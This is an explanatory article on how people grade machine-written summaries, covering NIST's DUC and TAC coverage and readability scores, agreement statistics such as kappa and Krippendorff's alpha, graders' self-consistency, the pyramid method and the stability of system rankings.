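# Human grading of machine-written summaries: inconsistency, disagreement and the pyramid method

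## What are people asked to judge when they grade a summary?

In automatic summarisation, a computer program shortens a text, or several texts on one subject, with the aim of keeping what matters. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s and have always found it hard to measure how well it works. A text has many acceptable summaries, which differ in wording and in what their writers thought important, so there is no single correct summary to compare against. Developers therefore rely on people's scores. They use them to compare systems and to check automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with human-written ones. Developers trust a metric more when its scores rise and fall with people's scores.

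Two graders often give the same summary different marks, and a single grader may do so on different days. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the pyramid method to address this. It replaces the grader's overall impression with a count of separate pieces of content, each weighted by the number of human-written summaries that contain it.

A grading exercise involves up to three texts. The source is the article or set of articles to be summarised. The peer summary is the one being graded, usually written by a machine, though organisers often include human-written ones for comparison. The reference summary is written by a human from the same source and serves as the standard. In some formats the grader compares the peer with the reference, and in others the grader judges the peer on its own or against a stated question. Lloret, Plaza and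 Aker (2017), in *The Challenging Task of Summary Evaluation*, call all of these intrinsic evaluation, which looks at the summary itself. Extrinsic evaluation measures how much a summary helps somebody with a further task, such as deciding whether a document is relevant.

### Coverage against a reference

Most of the field's conventions come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Between 2001 and 2007 NIST held the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), in which research groups ran their systems on the same news articles and NIST's assessors graded the summaries. Participation grew from 15 research groups to over three dozen in the first six years, according to *DUC in context*. In 2008 NIST moved the work into a broader series, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), starting with the *TAC 2008 Summarization Track*.

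For the first DUC, ten retired information analysts each chose six sets of about ten articles and wrote reference summaries of them at several lengths. The same analysts then graded the peer summaries. According to Harman and Over's *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, a single judge graded every peer summary for a given set of articles, so that a strict or lenient judge affected all the systems equally.

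The main measure of content was the coverage score. In the form that NIST used from 2002, graders and software produced it as follows.

1. A person reads the source articles and writes the reference summary.
2. Software splits the reference into units of roughly a clause each, known as elementary discourse units.
3. Software splits the peer summary into sentences.
4. The grader sees both texts side by side in a program called the Summary Evaluation Environment, takes the first unit of the reference, and marks every peer sentence that expresses at least some of the same facts.
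5. The grader considers the marked sentences together and estimates how much of the unit's meaning they express, choosing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.
6. The grader repeats steps 4 and 5 for each remaining unit. The mean of the percentages is the peer's coverage score.

In 2001 the choices in step 5 had been verbal, from "none" (0) to "all" (4), and NIST averaged them as though they were equally spaced. Harman and Over explain that the grading went clause by clause because earlier evaluations had shown that judges found it harder to make one decision about a whole summary than a series of decisions about its parts.

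Suppose a reference summary about a hurricane has four units: the storm struck on Tuesday, it killed 34 people, it ruined the coffee harvest, and the government asked for foreign aid. A peer summary reports that the hurricane hit on Tuesday and killed dozens. One grader might award 100% for the first unit, 60% for the second and nothing for the other two, for a coverage score of 40%. Another might give "dozens" 80%, for a score of 45%, and the instructions provide no way to decide which grader is right.

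Over and Liggett (2002), in *Introduction to DUC-2002*, also report a version of the score that rewards short summaries:

adjusted coverage = 2/3 × coverage + 1/3 × brevity

Brevity is the share of the allowed length that a summary leaves unused, or zero if the summary is at or over the limit. If the hurricane summary used 70 of its 100 words, its adjusted coverage would be 0.37, compared with 0.27 for a full-length summary with the same content. Over and Liggett thought the right size of the brevity bonus depended on the application.

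In the 2002 exercise, assessors judged 6,742 summaries, which meant 276,697 comparisons between a unit of a reference and a unit of a peer. Afterwards they complained of several problems, any of which could easily lead two careful graders to disagree. They missed having a 50% option. They were unsure whether a peer sentence had to make the same assertion as the reference unit before they marked it, or whether mentioning the same people and places was enough. Some reference units were too small to assert anything, so no peer sentence could match them. Sometimes a grader's knowledge of, for example, place names changed the verdict.

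Coverage scores are also low for reasons that have little to do with quality. In 2002, 62% of the reference units received a score of 0%. For human-written peer summaries the figure was still about 42%, which Over and Liggett attributed to real differences in content, since two competent people summarising the same articles had chosen to mention different things. A coverage score of 40% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a person would have scored on the same articles.

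Nenkova and Passonneau objected to using a single reference for this reason. They also doubted the percentages, since graders in DUC 2001 had repeated their own earlier judgement in only 82% of cases. The plain mean also gives every clause the same weight, so a peer loses as much for leaving out the coffee harvest as for leaving out the deaths. Over and Liggett had already asked whether NIST should rank the units by importance.

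### Ratings, responsiveness and choices between two summaries

Coverage ignores how a summary reads. In 2002 NIST dealt with that by asking graders to count faults. Twelve questions asked about how many capitalisation errors there were, how many pronouns lacked a clear antecedent, how many sentences seemed out of place, and so on, with the answers grouped as none, 1–5, 6–10 or more than 10. Most of the faults turned out to be rare. By 2005 NIST had moved to the format that is now most familiar, a 1-to-5 rating for each of several qualities. Dang, in *Overview of DUC 2005*, lists five:

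| Quality | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| Grammaticality | No fragments, missing words or stray formatting that make the text hard to read |
| Non-redundancy | No needless repetition of sentences, facts or names |
| Referential clarity | It is easy to tell who or what each noun and pronoun refers to |
| Focus | Every sentence relates to the rest of the summary |
| Structure and coherence | The text builds from sentence to sentence and is more than a heap of related facts |

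On the five-point scale, 1 meant "very poor", 3 "barely acceptable" and 5 "very good". Later projects kept the scale but changed the list of qualities. In SummEval, a much-used collection, summaries are graded on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

A summary can score well on these qualities and still be useless. NIST's baseline in 2005 was a program that copied the first 250 words of the most recent article. Among the 32 automatic systems, it ranked first on four of the five qualities because a journalist had written its sentences in that order. It ranked near the bottom on content.

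The content ranking that year came from a third format, responsiveness, which is one overall score for how well a summary meets a stated need for information. The grader needs only the question and the summaries, not a reference summary. The definition of responsiveness has changed, which matters when comparing results across years. In 2004 NIST's instruction sheet for graders, *Responsiveness Task*, had them read a question of the form "Who is X?" and grade each short summary from 0 to 4 relative to the others, on form as well as content. In 2005 NIST told graders to consider content alone as far as they could, on a scale of 1 to 5, and to use each score at least once per topic. A 4 on one topic was then not comparable with a 4 on another, so NIST converted the scores to ranks before averaging them. By 2011 responsiveness included form again. NIST's *TAC 2011 Guided Summarization Task Guidelines*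 define overall responsiveness as a judgement of content and readability together, and call for separate readability and pyramid scores as well.

The simplest format to explain to graders is to show them two summaries of the same source and ask which is better. Graders do not have to agree on what a score of 4 means, and a developer can rank systems by how often each one wins. But a choice does not show whether both summaries were good or both bad, or what was wrong with the loser. The number of pairs also grows quickly as systems are added. Comparing all 32 of the 2005 systems with each other would take 496 choices for every topic.

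### How agreement is measured

The obvious way to compare two people's grades of the same summaries is raw agreement, the share of items to which they gave the same label. On a five-point scale, it counts a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. It also includes agreement that happens by chance. If two graders each label a random 90% of summaries acceptable without reading them, they will agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 for both approving plus 0.1 × 0.1 for both rejecting).

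Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader used each label, as above. If the two graders agreed on 90% of the summaries, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. A weighted version gives partial credit when the two graders' labels are close on an ordered scale.

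Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two graders, and the user chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. For numerical ratings the usual choice is the squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Observed disagreement is then the average squared difference between scores for the same summary. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole collection, whether or not they belong to the same summary. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* calculates alpha this way.

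Take two graders and four summaries, with these scores:

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Summary 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 5, 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Case B | 5, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 4 |

In case A the squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so observed disagreement is 2/4 = 0.5. The eight scores make 28 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 128, so expected disagreement is 128/28 = 4.57. Alpha is 1 − 0.5/4.57 = 0.89, which is high.

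In case B the graders again match on two summaries and differ by one point on the other two, so observed disagreement is still 0.5. But the eight scores are now two 5s and six 4s. Only 12 of the 28 pairs of scores differ, each by one point, so expected disagreement is 12/28 = 0.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.43 = −0.17, which means agreement is worse than chance.

The graders in case B were no more careless than those in case A. All four summaries they graded were good, so the scores barely varied, and a one-point difference was as large as any in the data. Alpha can therefore fall when systems improve, even if the graders are just as careful. It would also fall if every summary were bad. Nenkova and Passonneau, following an earlier book of Krippendorff's, cite 0.67 as the value above which reliability is good. A researcher who applied that threshold mechanically would keep the graders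 in case A and retrain those in case B, probably to no effect.

The −0.17 is still informative. Krippendorff presents alpha as a guide to how far one can trust data to represent something worth analysing, and the scores in case B are useless for saying which of the four summaries is best, since the first grader prefers summary 1 and the second prefers summary 3. But the low figure cannot show that the graders have different standards, because they had almost nothing to disagree about in these four summaries. NIST's 2005 rule that some summary on each topic must receive each score avoids this problem by guaranteeing a spread, but it makes scores less comparable between topics.

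Kappa behaves in the same way, and *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains an extreme case. Two people checked single statements, rather than summaries, from the output of a question-answering system. For each statement, they said whether the passages that the system had retrieved supported it. On questions about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, they differed on 1 of 30 statements, and kappa was 0.

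One person marked all 30 statements as supported and the other marked 29, so observed agreement is 29/30. Chance agreement is 1 × 29/30 for "supported" plus 0 × 1/30 for "unsupported", which is also 29/30. The numerator of kappa, observed agreement minus chance agreement, is therefore zero. It would be zero however many statements the second person rejected, as long as the first accepted them all. Alpha for these 30 pairs of labels is also 0. In the same study, the two people judged whether each of 150 passages from an anatomy textbook was useful. They agreed on 96.7% of the passages, the same proportion as for the *Alice* statements, but both labels were common and kappa was 0.93.

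Rehman and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one label becomes more dominant. For the *Alice* statements it is 0.966. The same labels can therefore yield 0 or 0.966, depending on the model of chance, and neither number is evidence of whether the two people could reliably spot an unsupported statement, because they saw at most one. Di Eugenio and Glass had already complained in *The Kappa Statistic* (2004) that computational linguists largely neglected the effect of lopsided labels on kappa. A more refined coefficient doesn't remove the difficulty. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted, alpha-like measures may suit many language tasks better than kappa, but concede that their values are even harder to interpret. A coefficient is best read alongside the raw agreement and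 the spread of the scores.

### Agreement about rankings

Often only the order of the systems matters, not their exact scores. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. One common version, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of systems that both orderings place the same way round, subtracts the pairs they place opposite ways, and divides by the total number of pairs. If one grader ranks four systems A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's coefficient uses the differences in rank, and Pearson's correlation, also common in this literature, uses the scores themselves.

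Such a correlation can be computed at two levels, and the results may differ greatly. At system level, the researcher averages each system's scores over many source texts and then compares the averages. At summary level, the researcher compares the scores of individual summaries, typically different systems' summaries of one source, and then averages the correlations over sources. NIST's *TAC 2011 AESOP Task Guidelines*, written for a contest between automatic metrics, call for scores at both levels. Two graders who disagree about many individual summaries can still put the systems in nearly the same order, because averaging cancels much of the random error in single judgements. A grader's consistent preference for one system's style remains after averaging. *DUC in context* notes that most automatic summaries did not differ significantly in the DUC coverage results, so when two neighbouring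 systems change places in such a table, the change may not reflect a real difference in quality.

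## Does a grader give the same summary the same score twice?

Self-consistency is the degree to which one grader gives the same text the same score on different occasions. It affects every comparison between graders, because two people whose own scores vary between readings are unlikely to match each other. To measure it, a researcher has a grader score the same item twice, preferably without the grader noticing the repeat. Much of the evidence on summaries arose by accident, when several systems submitted the same sentence or whole summary and the grader scored each copy as it came up.

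### Choosing sentences a second time

Early summarisation programs copied sentences out of an article, so researchers asked people to do the same by hand and compared the results. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, found that people's choices varied less than random choices would have, but considerably more than those of programs that relied on high-frequency words. People and programs agreed very little on which sentences to choose. The programs' choices hardly differed, but this consistency was not evidence that they chose well, because they all worked on much the same principle.

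Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, found that people selected sentences with some consistency, but not much, whether the choices compared were two people's or one person's at different times. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, credit Rath and colleagues with the finding that one person picks different sentences at different times, but it comes from Part II, which Resnick wrote alone. Resnick suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. If so, someone who chooses a different set the second time may not have made a mistake either time.

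Indexers, who assign subject terms to documents so that others can find them, were also inconsistent. Mary Elizabeth Stevens collected the evidence in *Automatic Indexing* (1965), a survey for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). In one study, the same person indexed 60 documents from *The New York Times* twice, at different times, and the two sets of terms were 59% consistent on average. Another pair of researchers put indexers' consistency with themselves at about 50% and with each other at about 20%.

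A grader has less freedom than an indexer or a person choosing sentences, because the peer sentence and the reference unit are both fixed. The grader decides only how much of the reference unit the peer sentence expresses. If a grader answers "most" on Monday and "some" on Thursday for the same pair, either one answer was a mistake or the grader's standard has changed.

### The same sentence with two scores

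The first DUC, in 2001, provided a large test of this kind. Most systems built summaries by copying sentences from the source, so the same sentence often appeared in several summaries of one article. A single assessor graded all of those summaries against the same reference, and the software let the assessor score the sentence differently each time.

Lin and Hovy (2002), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, looked for such conflicts in the results. In the single-document task, where each summary covered one article, 1,076 of 5,921 judgements (18%) had conflicting scores. In the multi-document task, where each summary covered a set of articles, 528 of 6,963 (7.6%) did. Assessors had five answers to choose from, and they gave three different answers for the same comparison in 143 single-document cases and 27 multi-document cases.

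One of Lin and Hovy's examples shows how easily a grader's score can change. A reference sentence gave an earthquake's magnitude as 6.9 and its death toll as 3,000, perhaps 5,000. A system's summary gave the magnitude in one sentence and reported in another that thousands were feared dead. An assessor has to decide whether "thousands" is as good as the reference's figures, and might well decide differently after reading ten more summaries.

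The 18% probably understates how often assessors were inconsistent. Nenkova and Passonneau's figure of 82% for repeated judgements is 100% minus this 18%, so it assumes that the assessor made every judgement at least twice. Lin and Hovy do not say how many of the 5,921 comparisons came up more than once. An assessor could not be inconsistent about a sentence that only one system copied, so if the total includes such sentences, the rate among repeated judgements was higher than 18%. For the same reason, it is unsafe to conclude that assessors were more careful in the multi-document task. Systems had about ten articles to copy from, which gave them less reason to choose the same sentence, so there may have been fewer repeated judgements to compare.

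### How much the conflicts moved the ranking

To find out whether the conflicts mattered, Lin and Hovy calculated each system's coverage score (which they call retention) several times. They settled every conflict with the highest score the assessor had given to get an upper bound, and with the lowest to get a lower bound. If two systems' ranges overlap, the assessors' inconsistency is enough to put either system ahead.

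The multi-document task had 16 entries: 12 systems, two simple baselines and two sets of human-written summaries. One baseline scored between 14.0% and 15.4%, system L between 15.0% and 15.7%, and system P between 15.1% and 16.5%, so these three could finish in any order. But however the conflicts were resolved, the next system down could not score above 13.6%, and the next one up could not score below 17.6%. The entries formed seven groups separated in this way. The human-written summaries scored about 29%, while the best system scored below 19%.

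Lin and Hovy put the number of possible rankings at 162. They do not show the calculation, and the overlaps they list allow 72 orderings without ties (2 × 6 × 6). Both numbers are far smaller than the total number of ways to order 16 entries, which is about 21 trillion. Only 7 of the 120 pairs of entries had overlapping ranges.

The single-document results were much less settled. By the same test, 32 of the 91 pairs were indistinguishable, partly because the systems' scores were closer together and partly because there were more conflicts. The baseline could score from 30.1% to 34.0%, which overlapped with the ranges of six of the eleven systems, so finishing two places above another system was little evidence of being better.

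These ranges are not confidence intervals. They are too wide because it is very unlikely that every conflict would go in one system's favour, but they are also too narrow because they reflect inconsistency only where a sentence came up twice. The first set of human-written summaries in the single-document task had a range of only 0.2 points, and one system had no range at all, but the assessors may not have graded these entries any more consistently. People write summaries in their own words, so their sentences rarely match anyone else's, and the check cannot detect an inconsistent score for a sentence that appears only once. For the same reason, it would find few sentences to compare among systems that write their own sentences instead of copying them.

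Lin and Hovy recommended that graders judge each summary against each reference more than once, and that organisers ensure a single rating for each system unit. Software can easily enforce the second measure by applying a sentence's first score to every later copy. That would treat the systems equally, but if the first score was a mistake, every system with that sentence would get the same wrong score.

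In the same paper, Lin and Hovy report "inter-human agreement" of about 40% in the single-document task and 29% in the multi-document task. These figures are the coverage scores of the human-written peer summaries, or how much of one person's summary another person's summary expressed, not the rate at which two graders gave the same score. A year later, Lin and Hovy again gave inter-human agreement for 100-word summaries as a score of 0.40, alongside 0.65 for the best possible extracts of that length and 0.88 for the full text. The 0.88 must measure coverage, since the full text is not a grader. Two graders could agree completely that one person's summary covers 40% of another's, so the low figures are not evidence that graders are unreliable.

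### Whole summaries graded twice

NIST's later contests included repeats of entire summaries. In TAC, each research group could submit more than one version of its system, usually two, and versions that differed only slightly sometimes produced identical summaries. NIST shuffled the summaries for each topic and gave them all to one assessor, so the two copies were usually mixed in with 40 to 50 others. In *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012) found between 230 and 430 such pairs a year from 2008 to 2011.

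In 2011, each of seven assessors scored about 60 summaries twice. Owczarzak and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each assessor's first and second scores, separately for readability, responsiveness and the pyramid score (the total weight of the content units a summary expresses, divided by the maximum it could have expressed).

| Assessor | Readability | Responsiveness | Pyramid score |
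|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.975 |
| D | 0.866 | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| H | 0.783 | 0.808 | 0.935 |
| A | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.931 |
| F | 0.647 | 0.720 | 0.872 |
| E | 0.519 | 0.711 | 0.909 |
| C | 0.641 | 0.490 | 0.886 |

Some assessors were much more consistent than others. Assessor G was the most consistent on all three measures, while assessor C was among the bottom two on all three. The least consistent assessor was E for readability, C for responsiveness and F for pyramid scores. On readability, three of the seven assessors' agreement with themselves fell below the 0.67 threshold for good reliability.

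Low self-consistency also limits how well two graders can agree. If their errors are independent, we should not expect the correlation between their scores to exceed the square root of the product of their self-consistencies. If we use alpha as a rough estimate of the correlation between a grader's first and second scores, the limit for C and E on readability is √(0.641 × 0.519), or 0.58, even if they have the same idea of what makes a text readable. For G and D it is 0.87.

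The test may have understated how inconsistent assessors were. Both copies belonged to the same topic, so an assessor who recognised the second could repeat the earlier score from memory, and the figures cannot show whether standards drifted over weeks or months.

Assessors scored both readability and responsiveness by choosing a number according to written guidelines, but they were generally less consistent on readability. Owczarzak and colleagues infer that readability is inherently vaguer. That is plausible, but they do not report the spread of the scores, which also affects alpha.

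*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) found a similar difference between vague and definite judgements in audio description, a spoken account of what is on screen for blind and partially sighted viewers. Annotators rated descriptions for overall quality and tagged their errors, then repeated some of these annotations. On overall quality, the Italian annotator's kappa was 0.72 and the German annotator's was 0.80. For tags marking ungrammatical or disfluent text, kappa was between 0.56 and 0.72, but it fell to 0.29 for bad descriptions of characters and 0.04 for gaps in context. The last figure may only mean that the tag was rare, just as rejections were rare among the *Alice* statements. The Italian annotator also never awarded five stars, and so used only four points of the five-point scale.

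### Why the pyramid figures look so good

The pyramid alphas, from 0.87 to 0.98, are the highest in the table, but they measure whether the assessor reached the same total both times, which is easier than finding the same content. Suppose a summary says that a hurricane killed 34 people, struck on Tuesday and ruined the coffee harvest. These content units have weights of 4, 3 and 1. On first reading, an assessor credits only the deaths, for a total of 4. On second reading, the assessor credits only the day and the harvest, which also total 4. The scores are identical, although the assessor credited no unit both times.

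Owczarzak and colleagues therefore looked for a way to check the units themselves. When assessors find a content unit in a summary, they mark the words that express it. The check used a function in the pyramid software that takes the words marked in other summaries on the same topic and searches for them in a new one.

1. Set aside one summary that the assessor has already annotated.
2. Collect all the strings of words that the assessor marked in the remaining summaries on the topic.
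3. Search for those strings in the summary set aside, credit the matching units, and calculate an automatic pyramid score.
4. Subtract the automatic score from the assessor's own score for that summary.
5. Repeat for every summary, and average the differences for each topic and then for each assessor.

A consistent assessor should have marked everything the software finds, and perhaps some content that appears in no other summary, so the difference should be zero or positive. If it is negative, the assessor either missed content in this summary that they credited in another, or credited it in the other by accident.

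The check ranked the assessors in mostly the same order as alpha. The clearest exception was assessor A, who was among the most consistent on readability but not very good at selecting the same content units. Owczarzak and colleagues suggest that the two tasks require different skills and kinds of attention.

The check also misses some inconsistencies. It works fairly well when systems copy whole sentences from the source, but the software cannot recognise a paraphrase that nobody has marked. Because the result is an average, units that an assessor found only in one summary can offset units that the same assessor missed in another.

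### What happens without the least consistent graders

An organiser might discard the work of erratic assessors. Owczarzak and colleagues tried this on the 2011 data by removing all topics graded by the least consistent assessor, and then by the two least consistent, and ranking the systems again. They also measured how well ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts pairs of adjacent words, matched the assessors' scores for individual summaries, calculating a correlation for each assessor and taking the mean.

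| Score, and how they chose whom to remove | Rank correlation with the original order: one removed | Two removed | Mean summary-level correlation with ROUGE-2: all assessors | One removed | Two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, by alpha | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.579 | 0.626 | 0.628 |
| Responsiveness, by alpha | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.721 |
| Pyramid, by alpha | 0.978 | 0.960 | 0.771 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
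| Pyramid, by automatic check | 0.975 | 0.943 | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.741 |

The system ranking changed so little that Owczarzak and colleagues called it "surprisingly stable". Each system's score is an average over dozens of topics, and NIST had divided the topics fairly evenly among the assessors, so no single person had much influence. But the old and new rankings also share most of their data, since removing two of seven assessors leaves about five-sevenths of the topics, and any two rankings with that much in common will be similar.

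A rank correlation of 0.943 is not quite as reassuring as it looks. Among 50 systems, it corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of nearly five places, which would not turn a poor system into a good one but could easily reorder the top five. Some of the movement may have come from having fewer topics rather than from removing erratic graders. Checking this would require removing consistent assessors' topics instead and seeing whether the ranking moved as much. Owczarzak and colleagues do not report that comparison.

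Removing assessors made more difference for individual summaries, where errors are not averaged out. The correlation with ROUGE-2 rose from 0.771 to 0.828 when the assessor with the least consistent pyramid scores was removed. ROUGE-2 always gives the same text the same score, so an inconsistent assessor is bound to match it poorly. Removing that assessor raises the mean correlation without improving the metric itself. When Owczarzak and colleagues used the automatic check to choose whom to remove, the correlation fell. This fits the hurricane example, since an assessor can select units inconsistently and still arrive at much the same totals.

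At system level, discarding data mostly did not help ROUGE-2. Its correlation with responsiveness fell from 0.930 to 0.904 when two assessors were removed, which suggests that even the erratic assessors' scores contained more information than noise. Removing their topics tended to help CLASSY, a family of metrics that learn from earlier years' human scores, but none of the improvements was statistically significant.

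Removing erratic graders also doesn't resolve disagreements between graders who are each consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. But agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The two results are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with annotators having fairly settled but different ideas of what it means for two texts to say the same thing.

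## Do system rankings survive a change of judge or reference summary?

A new judge or a new reference summary can change the score of a single peer summary by almost half. Averages over many summaries vary much less, so a good system usually still ranks above a bad one, but systems with similar scores often swap ranks. NIST tested this in each of its first three DUCs, and Harman and Over report the results.

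### Three experiments at NIST

In 2001 NIST changed the reference and kept the judge. For 20 sets of articles, someone who had not done the original grading scored every peer summary twice, once against each of two other people's references. In 2002 NIST kept the reference and changed the judge, with three new judges scoring the peer summaries for six sets. In 2003 NIST changed both. Four people wrote references for each of 30 sets, and each scored the peer summaries against their own reference, much as NIST's judges normally did.

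| | DUC 2001 | DUC 2002 | DUC 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Reference | Judge | Both |
| Sets of articles | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Scores compared for each peer summary | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest score, as a share of the highest | 47.8% | 47.6% | 69.1% |
| Correlation between systems' median scores | 0.64 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 0.79 to 0.90 |

The gaps for 2001 and 2002 are for 50-word summaries. For 200-word summaries they were somewhat smaller, at 42.5% and 37.1%.

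The 69.1% does not show that changing both the judge and the reference had the largest effect. If scores vary at random, the gap between the highest and lowest of four scores is on average about 1.8 times the gap between two. Allowing for this, the underlying variation was probably about the same in 2001 and 2003, and smaller in 2002. This suggests that the choice of reference matters more than the choice of judge, although six sets are too few to be sure.

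The 2001 references show how much two people's summaries can differ. Summarizing a set of articles about crashes of US military aircraft, Judge B wrote that crashes happen more often than one might suspect, that only the worst attract much press coverage, and that investigations always follow. Judge H listed the aircraft by year and type: "1988 crashes included four F-16s, two F-14s", and so on, ending with 17 helicopters in 1990. A system that reported the loss of an F-16 in 1988 would earn credit against H's reference and almost none against B's.

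H may have often written this way. *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire* (Nenkova, 2005) reproduces another summary labelled H from the same year, on hurricanes, and it too is mostly a list of names, places and dates. F's summary of the same articles explains what makes hurricanes more frequent and why the potential for damage was growing. Systems that include many details presumably have an advantage when H writes the reference.

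On average, two 50-word references for the same articles shared only 15% of their distinct words. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted how much the scores would differ. Harman and Over suspect that judges could allow for differences in wording, and that the scores differed mainly because the references differed in content. Even the two references with the most words in common, on the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, gave different figures for how much oil had escaped (8.4 million and 11.3 million gallons).

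### When averaging helps

Suppose system A deserves a coverage score of 30% and system B deserves 25%, but every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a single set of articles, B will score higher than A 36% of the time. Averaging over 25 sets divides the standard deviation of the error by five, the square root of 25, so B will score higher only 4% of the time.

Differences in strictness are easy to deal with. If one judge gives system A 30% and system B 25%, and a stricter judge scores both 10 points lower, both judges rank A first. But if the strict judge grades only A and the other judge grades only B, B wins by 25% to 20%. NIST prevents this by having one judge grade all the summaries for a given set of articles.

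A judge's preference for one system is more of a problem. If a judge likes B's style enough to give it 8 extra points, B's score rises from 25% to 33%, ahead of A's 30%, and having that judge grade more sets makes the result more certain. Adding judges helps if their tastes differ, but not if they all share the preference. If one judge in ten has it and all ten grade the same number of sets, B's average rises by only 0.8 points and A stays ahead.

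A large study of machine translation illustrates the benefits of averaging and of giving one person every system's output. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 systems translating into German and 13 into Chinese. Two translators' rankings of the German systems had an average Kendall's tau of 0.40 on a single document and 0.69 over all the documents they had both marked. For Chinese, tau rose from 0.29 to 0.85.

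Riley and colleagues then drew many smaller studies from these data and checked whether the statistically significant differences between systems in each study pointed the same way in the others. For German, agreement on all of these differences was about twice as likely when one translator marked every system's version of a document as when translations were assigned without grouping.

In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), Steen and Markert had crowd workers judge the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries of 100 news articles, written by four systems and by people. The workers agreed little on individual summaries, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.43. Steen and Markert then repeatedly split the judgements into two halves that had no graders or articles in common, and compared the systems' average scores in each half. The correlations between the halves averaged between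 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the quality judged and the format.

Those correlations are so high partly because the systems' scores were far apart. On a seven-point scale, average coherence ranged from 3.5 to 5.3. The human-written summaries and one of the systems had close scores, 4.33 and 4.17, and their order reversed when graders ranked the summaries instead of rating them.

### Did NIST's judges favour particular systems?

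Harman and Over looked for such preferences with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible causes. Each cause gets an F value, which compares the variation linked to it with the variation left unexplained. A value near 1 means that the cause made no more difference than noise. These are the results for 2003:

| Source of variation | F |
|---|---|
| Judge (some were stricter than others) | 47.7 |
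| System (some were better than others) | 32.5 |
| Set of articles (some were easier to summarise) | 15.6 |
| Judge and set together (a judge was stricter on some sets) | 4.4 |
| System and set together (a system did better on some sets) | 3.7 |
| Judge and system together (a judge favoured some systems) | 1.1 |

The last line, the combined effect of judge and system, matters most for a change of judge. Its p-value is 0.29, so if no judge favoured any system, chance alone would still produce an effect at least this large 29% of the time. Harman and Over write that all three combined effects are significant, but their table contradicts this for judge and system.

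Changes in the systems' relative scores from one set of articles to another are more worrying. They account for about 30% of all the variation in the table, though some of that is noise, while overall differences between systems account for only 9%. A different selection of articles may therefore change the ranking more than a different judge would.

The finding about preferences may not apply to modern systems, whose styles can differ more than those of programs that mostly copied sentences. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked people to choose between summaries by freelance writers and summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Across 100 pairs, the graders as a group liked the two equally, but their individual preferences varied widely (alpha was only 0.07). One grader, who had also written some of the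 freelance summaries and tended to rephrase the article, preferred the model 57% of the time even though it copied much more. Because the graders disagreed so much, a different panel could easily have favored one side.

### How many reversals a correlation of 0.64 allows

Harman and Over call the stability of the 2001 ranking surprising and say their results suggest it but don't prove it. A correlation of 0.64 is not very high. If the two sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, about 28% of pairs of systems would change order, or about 18 of the 66 pairs among the 12 systems compared in 2001. Even at 0.90, the best figure from 2003, about one pair in seven would change order.

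The 0.64 is also imprecise because it comes from only 12 systems. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.89, so the stability of the rankings could be anywhere from very low to very high.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, found similar uncertainty in the correlations between automatic metrics and human scores. They repeatedly drew random samples of both the systems and the source texts, and recalculated the correlation each time. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, with 16 systems and 100 articles, the 95% interval for Kendall's tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 might therefore rank between 9% and 54% of system pairs differently from people. On TAC 2008, with 58 systems, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

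When Deutsch and colleagues resampled only the source texts, their 95% confidence intervals for system-level correlations were much too narrow, containing the correlation for a new group of systems and texts only 58% to 70% of the time. Adding more articles would not have been enough to fix this, because much of the uncertainty came from which systems were included.

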